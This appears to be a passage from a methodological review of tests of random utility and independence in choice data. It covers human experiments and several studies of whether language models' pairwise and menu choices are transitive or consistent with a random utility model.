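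To check the tests' error rates, Cha and colleagues simulated i.i.d. data from several sets of choice probabilities. At a nominal rate of 5 per cent, the variance test wrongly rejected between 4.2 and 5.6 per cent of the time, and the correlation test between 4.3 and 6.4 per cent. Some of these deviations may be more than simulation noise, but they are far too small to explain four and six significant results among 18 people. Cha and colleagues also reported that the variance test's error rate changed from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent when they swapped the coding of the two options. That change must come from the simulation, because two answers that differ still differ after both are recoded, so the swap leaves every reversal count the same.

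For the second objection, they applied both statistics to all three sets of gambles. According to their table, seven participants had at least one significant result in the first cash set, seven in the second and six in the non-cash set. No participant had one in every set, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because we would expect only about one person to do so if results in the three sets were unrelated. Five people had significant results in both cash sets, compared with about three expected if the results were unrelated. Altogether, 29 of the 108 tests were significant, and chance would produce about five.

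For their third objection, Cha and colleagues used a test by Jared Smith and William Batchelder, who had also developed the shuffling method that Birnbaum adapted. The test counts how often the answer for each pair of gambles changes from one presentation to the next. If choices are i.i.d. and the probability of choosing the first gamble is θ, each of the 19 steps is a reversal with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so the expected number of reversals is 38θ(1 − θ). Cha and colleagues estimated θ from the observed frequency and rejected i.i.d. sampling if the count was more than about two standard errors from the expected number. Only 17 of 540 tests (3 per cent) were significant, and Cha and colleagues concluded that the data had passed "with flying colors".

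The test is less demanding than this suggests. Their standard error is calculated as if successive reversals were independent, which is correct only when θ is one-half, and as if θ were known rather than estimated from the same answers. Together, these assumptions make the margin much too wide for lopsided pairs. In the worked sequence, the formula gives an expected 4.8 reversals with a standard error of 1.9. But if we shuffle 17 ones and three zeros, the standard deviation of the number of reversals is only about 1.05.

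When a participant gives the same answer 18 times out of 20, the test cannot reject, because there can only be one to four reversals and the acceptance range runs from about 0.1 to 6.8. The average reversal counts that Birnbaum reports imply that, for five of the 18 participants, at least eight of the ten pairs in the first cash set were this lopsided or more so.

Birnbaum's reply, also from 2013, focused on the more basic point that a test of one pair at a time cannot detect dependence between answers to different pairs, just as separate histograms of height and weight cannot show whether the two are correlated. He also reported that the correlation between reversals and the gap between rounds was positive in 42 of the 54 data sets, although half should be negative under i.i.d. sampling. The extra data therefore strengthened his case, even though no one person's results were significant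 in every set.

The evidence suggests, as Birnbaum argued, that the answers were not i.i.d., but it does not show that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober were wrong about transitivity. Cha and colleagues dropped the first four presentations of every pair, where the participant in the worked example had answered differently, and tested the RUM again. Three data sets then violated it significantly, up from two. This check addresses only changes early in the session, but Birnbaum agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak.

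### A purpose-built experiment on the previous choice

Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested whether a person's last choice affects the next one. Each of the 204 participants made 100 choices between a riskier and a safer lottery. A random draw at the end selected one choice to determine the payment, so participants had no financial reason to balance one choice against another.

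The 100 choices formed two sequences of 50, with a short survey between them. The same 12 target pairs appeared in both sequences. A conditioning pair just before each target made the riskier lottery attractive in one sequence and the safer lottery attractive in the other, so most participants faced the same target twice, each time after a different choice.

Wilcox compared each participant's two answers to each target. If the preceding choices differed, the participant scored 1 for choosing the riskier lottery only after a risky choice, −1 for choosing it only after a safe choice, and 0 for giving the same answer both times. If the preceding choices were of the same kind, the target scored 0. A positive average would mean that people tend to repeat the kind of choice they just made, and a negative average would mean that they tend to alternate.

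The average was 0.0069, with a standard error of 0.0084 and a 95 per cent interval from about −0.01 to 0.02, so Wilcox found no significant effect in either direction. The share of risky choices on the targets differed by 0.004 between the first and second halves, with a standard error of 0.009, so there was no significant drift either.

This result is compatible with Birnbaum's. Wilcox tested whether each choice was affected by the one just before it, which was always about a different pair, while Birnbaum's statistics are sensitive to changes in preference over many rounds. If some people persist and others alternate, these tendencies could also offset each other in Wilcox's average. He limits his conclusion to experiments with similar lotteries, one pair per screen and random payment. The result is therefore weak evidence about language models in conversations.

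### What changes with a language model

The dispute over human choices was hard to settle because the samples were small. With 20 answers, an autocorrelation of 0.3 would be significant only about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 answers, the standard error falls to about 0.02, so an analyst would almost certainly detect the same autocorrelation. Using fresh contexts also rules out carryover between answers, which can't be done with people.

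In large samples, by contrast, even harmless departures from independence become statistically significant. An autocorrelation of 0.05 in 2,000 answers is more than two standard errors from zero, but it increases the standard error of a choice frequency by only about 5 per cent. The analyst should therefore report the size of the dependence and its effect on the standard error, as well as the p-value.

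For fresh-context data, the analyst should sort the replies by time before checking for autocorrelation or comparing early and late frequencies. A sudden change in many menus at once suggests an update to the model. To look for shared random numbers, the analyst can use Birnbaum's variance statistic with one row per seed and one column per menu. If the seeds link the menus, the reversal counts will vary more than they do in the shuffled tables. Ali exposed the effect of shared seeds in a similar way, by comparing answers before and after shuffling them across rounds.

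Conversational data can pass all these checks even though the conversation has changed the choice probabilities. Suppose a model picks laptop A half the time in a fresh context, and therefore also in the first answer of a conversation. Once the context contains an earlier question about laptops, it picks A 80 per cent of the time, whatever it answered before. From the second answer on, the draws are independent with a constant probability. In 50 conversations of 20 answers, the autocorrelations, the number of runs and the variance between conversations would all look normal. The first half of each conversation would contain 77 per cent As on average and the second half 80 per cent, a difference that is easy to miss. But the model would pick A about 78.5 per cent of the time overall, instead of 50 per cent.

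### Comparing the two modes directly

The only way to find such a shift is to collect the same choices in both modes. Wilcox discusses the equivalent question of whether a person is as likely to choose a lottery in a long experiment as in an experiment with only that choice. He calls this property behavioral incentive compatibility and distinguishes it from independence between successive choices. Tests of it on people have given mixed results. They are also awkward to run because a person who has made one isolated choice is no longer new to the task, whereas a language model can make any number of isolated choices.

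The comparison takes five steps:

1. Use the same menus, wording, system prompt, model version and decoding settings in both modes, with the same balance of option orders and labels.
2. Alternate between fresh requests and conversations throughout the collection period, so that a model update affects both.
3. Randomise the order of the menus in each conversation.
4. For each menu, subtract the fresh-context frequency from the frequency in conversations.
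5. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations but resamples the fresh requests one by one.

The fifth step can change the result. Suppose a model picks A in 50 per cent of 400 fresh requests and in 58 per cent of 400 answers from 50 conversations, eight per conversation. If the analyst treats all the answers as independent, the difference of 8 percentage points has a standard error of 3.5 points and appears significant. With a within-conversation correlation of 0.3, the correct standard error is 5.0 points, and the difference is not significant. Collecting 200 conversations instead of 50 would reduce the standard error to 3.3 points, which would make the same difference significant.

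With many menus, a few will differ significantly by chance. The analyst can guard against this by summing the squared differences over all menus and testing the total. The bootstrap can supply the reference distribution if the analyst first centres each menu's resampled differences on zero by subtracting the observed difference. Comparing the sums round each cycle directly is also worthwhile, because small shifts in the same direction can matter more there than in any single menu.

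The first answer in each conversation can serve as a control, because its choice probabilities should match those of the fresh request if the prompts are identical. If they differ, something else has changed, such as the system message or a hidden setting. When the first answers match but later ones don't, plotting the difference by turn shows whether the shift appears at once or builds up.

The two modes can differ even when a test finds no significant difference, so the analyst should decide beforehand how large a shift would matter and check that the confidence interval excludes it. For the triangle inequality, a shift of d in each of the three probabilities can move their sum by 3d. If the sum in conversations is 2.1, shifts of just over 0.03 per pair could account for the whole violation. The intervals would have to exclude shifts of that size before the analyst could conclude that fresh-context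 choices also violate the inequality.

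## Judging a reported violation

A claim that a language model violates random utility can rest on very different tests. Five questions help to establish what a study found:

1. **Which model class did the researchers test?** Rejecting a single noisy order leaves open every other distribution over rankings.
2. **How did they separate contexts?** Each choice should come from a new request, with nothing shared between requests, such as a seed.
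3. **Which decoding settings applied?** The same model can pass at one temperature and fail at another.
4. **What did they pool?** Apart from sampling error, pooling can hide failures of the RUM but can't create them.
5. **How large was the departure?** A p-value depends on the number of draws as well as on the size of the violation.

The same questions apply to a study that reports few violations or none.

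### Few violations in older models

Song and colleagues tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024. The models chose between simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The researchers took three sets of five gambles from Tversky's 1969 experiment and two more sets from a later study of human choice. Each model saw all 20 ordered pairs in each set, in six formats and with ten seeds, for a total of 60,000 separate trials across the ten models. The researchers pooled the two orders but analysed each format separately, so each model gave 20 answers per pair in each format.

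They tested the RUM in the wide sense and weak stochastic transitivity. Of the 300 data sets, ten gave substantial evidence against the RUM, and one of these also violated weak stochastic transitivity. All the violations came from chat or instruct models. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the 11 violations, and formats that gave the chance of winning as a percentage accounted for eight.

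These counts depend on what the study treats as evidence. If all choice probabilities are equally likely beforehand, 5 per cent of the prior weight lies in the RUM region. The Bayes factor for the RUM is then the share of posterior weight in that region divided by 5 per cent.

- The researchers counted a violation when the factor fell below 0.316, which means that less than 1.6 per cent of the weight remains in the RUM region.
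- They counted substantial support for the RUM when the factor exceeded 3.16. This takes only 16 per cent of the weight.
- They treated anything in between as inconclusive, so the 290 data sets without a RUM violation are not necessarily 290 passes.

With 20 answers per pair, only a large observed departure reaches the violation threshold. If only one triangle inequality is in doubt, the observed frequencies around its cycle must sum to roughly 2.4. Assuming independent answers, a model with a true sum of 2.2 would reach that in only about one in eight data sets.

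The passes are also hard to interpret because a model can pass without any preference. Suppose a model always answers "1", whatever the gambles. After pooling the two orders, every frequency is exactly one-half. The Bayes factor for the RUM is then about 19, close to its maximum of 20, while the factor for weak stochastic transitivity is about 1. A model with a firm ranking, which picks the same gamble 20 times out of 20 in every pair, would instead show more support for weak stochastic transitivity than for the RUM.

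Song and colleagues report that the base models consistently favoured the RUM over weak stochastic transitivity, and that all the other models except Llama 3 70B Instruct generally did too. Position bias or indifference could explain this pattern, but so could moderately noisy preferences. Separate results for the two orders would help to distinguish these explanations.

The study does not report the temperature or any truncation, and the reused seeds could have made the evidence look stronger or weaker. The study therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that large violations were rare when these older models chose between gambles without reasoning first.

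### What a good fit to one order establishes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two possible outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers used an algorithm to select the comparisons that seemed most informative. They presented each selected pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

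They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own mean utility μ and its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. They take a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences, and report that larger models' preferences are more coherent and better represented by utilities.

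Thurstone's model is a RUM because every draw of the utilities produces a ranking, so choices that matched its fitted probabilities exactly would satisfy the RUM. But the researchers measured the fit by test accuracy, and high accuracy at predicting which option a model usually picks is neither necessary nor sufficient for a RUM. For example, if a model picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9 and C over A with probability 0.4, the order ABC predicts all three majority choices, but no RUM can produce those probabilities. The agent with three equally weighted rankings satisfies the RUM, even though no single order predicts all its majority choices.

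High accuracy means that a single ranking matches most of the majority choices. This helps identify what a model tends to favour, but it is a different property from having a stable distribution over rankings.

The cycle rate in the same study says more about the RUM. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that the preferences among them form a cycle. For the largest models it was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for coin tosses. If the answers to the three pairs are independent, the chance that all three follow a given cycle is at least

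P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) − 2.

The chance that at least one answer goes against the cycle is at most the sum of the three separate chances, so an average cycle probability below 0.01 means that the average excess over 2 is also below 0.01. Large violations could still occur in a small share of the 20.7 million possible triples, or within a single presentation order.

The cycle rate can be lower in larger models even if their preferences are no better ordered. Suppose a model follows the logit formula with three options whose scores are spaced one unit apart. Its preferences are perfectly ordered, but independent answers form a cycle 13 per cent of the time. If the scores are four units apart, the rate falls to about 0.06 per cent. Dividing the temperature by four has the same effect. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more decisive, so sharper probabilities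 may account for part of the decline.

### Rejecting one noisy order

Chawla and colleagues tested only the independent-noise model. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks:

- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a runaway car sacrifice?
- Which of two American cities has more people?
- Which of two isotopes has the longer half-life?

The researchers showed the language models each pair in four wordings and both orders. They measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity with a deficit score. For three options ranked A, B and C by average win rate, the deficit is the amount by which P(A over C) falls short of the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C), or zero if it does not. They averaged the deficit over all triples and compared the result with 1,000 artificial data sets from a statistical model with a single noisy ranking.

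The observed deficit was significantly larger than in the artificial data for nearly all the pooled data sets. To check whether pooling had caused this, the researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. All these tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, and most had a p-value of 0.001, the smallest reported. The table gives each model's median excess over the artificial data across the eight combinations, in percentage points.

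| Task | Smallest excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.1 (Gemma 4 31B) | 5.8 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Moral dilemmas | 2.6 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 9.2 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| City populations | 0.02 (Qwen 3.6 35B) | 6.3 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Half-lives | 1.9 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 7.7 (OLMo 3 7B) |

The p-values alone don't show how widely these results differ in size. Qwen's excess on city populations is 0.02 percentage points, too small to matter for almost any purpose, while OLMo's excess on moral dilemmas is several hundred times larger.

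The rejection does not extend to every distribution over rankings, because a RUM in the wide sense can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues do not test the triangle inequalities.

The test does not even rule out every model with one fixed score per option. Take a Thurstone model in which A has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 3. B and C have means of 1 and 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then

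P(A over B) = 0.53, P(B over C) = 0.92 and P(A over C) = 0.65.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least 0.92. It fails because A's utility varies so much that A often loses to C despite its higher mean. Chawla and colleagues reject the single-order approach and cite *Utility Engineering* as an example of it, but that paper fits a model that allows a different variance for each outcome, so the model can produce such violations.

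Unequal variances cannot produce a majority cycle, because the option with the higher mean still wins at least half the time. GPT-OSS 20B shows such a cycle in the moral dilemmas. It usually sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If this cycle is more than sampling error, no Thurstone model with independent utilities can explain it, although a mixture of rankings can.

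The artificial data are also approximate, because the method used to generate them assumes that the choice probability depends only on the difference between two options' average win rates. Suppose one option always beats the runner-up, and both always beat the other 48. Their average win rates differ by 1/49, or about two percentage points. Two middling options with the same difference might be almost evenly matched, but the method gives both pairs the same probability. This approximation is unlikely to explain a deficit of nine points, but it is a reason for caution about very small ones.

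A more serious gap is that the models identified their choice by a random letter, and the letters were not redrawn for each request. In the published pseudocode, the researchers draw two letters once for each pair of items and keep them for every request about that pair. Suppose a model is indifferent between the items but, in every pair of letters, picks one letter 75 per cent of the time. In a quarter of all triples, this bias will by chance favour the items in a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). If the letters stay with their items in both orders, the three probabilities then sum to 2.25, which violates even the RUM. Separating the data by wording and order does not remove this effect, because the letters within each part stay the same. Chawla and colleagues mention that one could also analyse fixed labels separately, but they did not do so. Drawing new letters for every request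 would avoid the problem.

The study sampled at each model's default temperature, which can differ between models. For one-token answers to a fixed prompt, temperature does not change whether the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and top-p truncation cannot create a violation. Either claim may not hold for models that reason before they answer. The study also gives no value for M, the number of samples per condition.

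### Can pairwise choices identify a mixture?

Chawla and colleagues reject a single order and also fit a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and rate of random answers. They interpret the components as different preferences within one language model. To judge this interpretation, we need to know whether separate pairwise choices can reveal such components.

If component k has weight πₖ, the probability of choosing A over B is

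P(A over B) = π₁p₁(A over B) + π₂p₂(A over B) + …

Each request draws its own component, so the data contain information only about these averages. Two mixtures with the same averages fit any set of answers equally well. The table shows how different such mixtures can be with three options.

| Source of the choices | Each pair | A from {A, B, C} | B from {A, B, C} | C from {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
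| Half ABC, half CBA | 50–50 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Half BAC, half CAB | 50–50 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Random choice | 50–50 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With three options, choices from pairs alone can't distinguish a model that follows each of two opposite rankings half the time from one that is indifferent. Adding the menu of all three options distinguishes them without a conversation, because the pairs and the full menu together determine the weights of all six rankings.

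With four options, even a complete set of menus may not identify the mixture of rankings. An equal mixture of ABCD and BADC gives the same choice probabilities in every menu as an equal mixture of ABDC and BACD. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need to see which answer about C and D accompanies each answer about A and B. This requires answers based on the same draw of a ranking, which separate requests never provide.

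Assuming that each component follows the Bradley-Terry curve narrows the possible mixtures. Fifty items give 1,225 pairwise frequencies, which can constrain a fit of five components with 254 free parameters (245 scores, five rates of random answers and four weights). But the resulting components depend on that assumption. If a different process produced the choices, such as one with unequal variances or a preference for certain letters, the fit could use extra components to imitate it.

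The researchers tested the method on synthetic data generated from their own model. The method recovered the components well when there were few and less well when there were five. They state that recovery is faithful for up to four components, although the main simulations cover only one, two, three and five. The simulations show that the method can find a mixture of this type when one exists, but not how often it would find several components in data generated by a different process.

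Some fits also come close to the limit of five components. The effective number of components, which equals five when all five have the same weight, was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas and 4.86 for OLMo on city populations. The narrow interval around the DeepSeek figure, from 4.86 to 4.91, assumes that the fitted model is correct and has at most five components, so the figure is not a count of DeepSeek's value systems.

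The results on held-out pairs are stronger evidence. The researchers hid all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat both a standard Bradley-Terry model and one with added random answers, and it gained most on half-lives and moral dilemmas. A single Bradley-Terry order therefore misses structure that helps predict new choices. But the researchers did not test a Thurstone model with unequal variances or a model of intransitive preferences, so the results do not show that a mixture is the right explanation.

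In DeepSeek-R1's fit for city populations, Denver ranks third in two components with a combined weight of 41 per cent, but 41st in the dominant component. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items, but acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several components and that they have no independent evidence for the components they infer.

### Two rejections from millions of choices

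Chang and colleagues tested the RUM in the wide sense on two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models had to buy one Apple Watch for themselves from a menu drawn from 18 watches, described by features such as size, colour and price. The 8,807 menus included all 153 pairs, all 816 sets of three and 3 per cent of the possible menus of each larger size. Each model received 2,000 queries per menu, about 17.6 million in total, and the watches appeared in a new random order each time.

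The test rejected the random utility model (RUM) for both language models, with p-values that round to 0.000. Averaging over random orders does not create RUM violations, so it cannot explain these rejections.

The reported distances are 13.390 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.221 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each is the square root of the summed squared differences between the observed frequencies and those of the nearest RUM, over all options in all menus. The distance grows with the number of menus, so it is hard to interpret by itself. To make it easier to interpret, we can calculate how much probability would have to move from one option to another in every menu to produce the same distance. Moving an amount s in each of m menus gives a distance of d = s√(2m), so s = d/√(2m).

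The next table applies this formula. The last row uses the same paper's pilot study of human choice, in which participants chose from menus drawn from 25 options.

| Data | Menus | Distance | Equivalent shift in every menu | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 8,807 | 13.390 | 10.1 percentage points | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8,807 | 7.221 | 5.4 percentage points | 0.000 |
| Human pilot study | 301 | 2.299 | 9.4 percentage points | 0.139 |

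Per menu, the human data are almost as far from the RUM as GPT-6 Luna's, but their departure is not statistically significant. Sampling error is much larger in the human data and may account for much of their distance from the RUM. The two p-values therefore don't show that GPT-6 Luna departs further from the RUM than people do.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the distance from the RUM region runs from 11.942 to 14.836 for GPT-6 Luna and from 5.453 to 8.988 for DeepSeek. Chang and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how far sampling error moves the observed frequencies. They then added the 95th percentile of this movement, about 1.45 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.77 for DeepSeek, to the measured distance and subtracted it to get the two ends of the interval. This works because the distance cannot change by more than the frequencies move. The method is conservative because most sampling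 error does not point directly towards or away from the RUM region.

The movement shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. With 20 queries per menu instead of 2,000, it would be ten times as large, and both intervals would include zero even if the estimated distances stayed the same. With 2,000 queries, a departure equivalent to a shift of just over one percentage point in every menu would be enough to exclude zero from GPT-6 Luna's interval. A study of this size will detect departures that make no practical difference, so its p-value shows only that the departure is not zero. Here the lower ends of the intervals are equivalent to shifts of 9.0 and 4.1 percentage points, which are not negligible.

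The two intervals do not overlap, so Chang and colleagues conclude, at the 10 per cent significance level, that DeepSeek departs less from stochastic rationality. The level is 10 per cent because each of the two intervals has a 5 per cent chance of missing its true distance.

A model can also be closer to the RUM because it chooses more randomly. A model that picks each watch on the menu with equal probability satisfies the RUM exactly. If a model picks at random like this in a share λ of requests and chooses as before in the rest, its distance falls to at most (1 − λ) times the original. A version of GPT-6 Luna that picked at random in 46 per cent of requests would therefore be no further from the RUM than DeepSeek.

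The widths of the intervals suggest that DeepSeek's choices vary more than GPT-6 Luna's. For n independent draws, the expected squared sampling error for one menu is the probability that two answers to it differ, divided by n. The half-widths therefore imply that two answers to the same menu differ about 71 per cent of the time for DeepSeek and 48 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. DeepSeek may be closer to the RUM partly because its answers to the same menu are less consistent.

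The single distance also doesn't show which menus cause the failure. About two-thirds of the menus contain seven to 11 watches, so long lists contribute heavily to the total. The models might satisfy the RUM on pairs and fail only when they compare many products at once. Testing the pairs alone, then adding the menus of three, then the longer ones, would show the menu size at which the violation begins.

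The description of the experiment and the supplement's sections on statistical inference and the sample prompt don't give the temperature or any truncation settings, or state whether the models reasoned before answering or how the researchers separated contexts. The sample prompt contains one question and no earlier choices, which suggests fresh contexts but doesn't confirm them. The rejections therefore apply to the two models under the settings used, and a reader can't tell whether they would hold at another temperature.

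Together, this result and the one on Llama also don't show that newer models are less consistent. Chang and colleagues collected 100 times as many answers per menu and used much longer menus, so they could detect violations that Song and colleagues would almost certainly have missed.

### What each study controlled

| Study | Controlled | Left open or did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Separate trials, exact model files, both orders, separate analysis of each format | Temperature and truncation; effect of reused seeds; role of position bias in the passes; modest violations |
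| Mazeika and colleagues | Independent samples, both orders | Whether the full choice probabilities fit a RUM; how much of the trend with model size comes from sharper probabilities |
| Chawla and colleagues | Wording and order, through separate analyses | Whether the choices fit a RUM in the wide sense; effect of letter labels; whether the inferred components exist; number of samples per condition |
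| Chang and colleagues | Random order in every query, large samples, a test of the RUM in the wide sense | Temperature, truncation, reasoning and separation of contexts, none of which the description of the experiment gives; which menus cause the failure; how far randomness explains the gap between the models |
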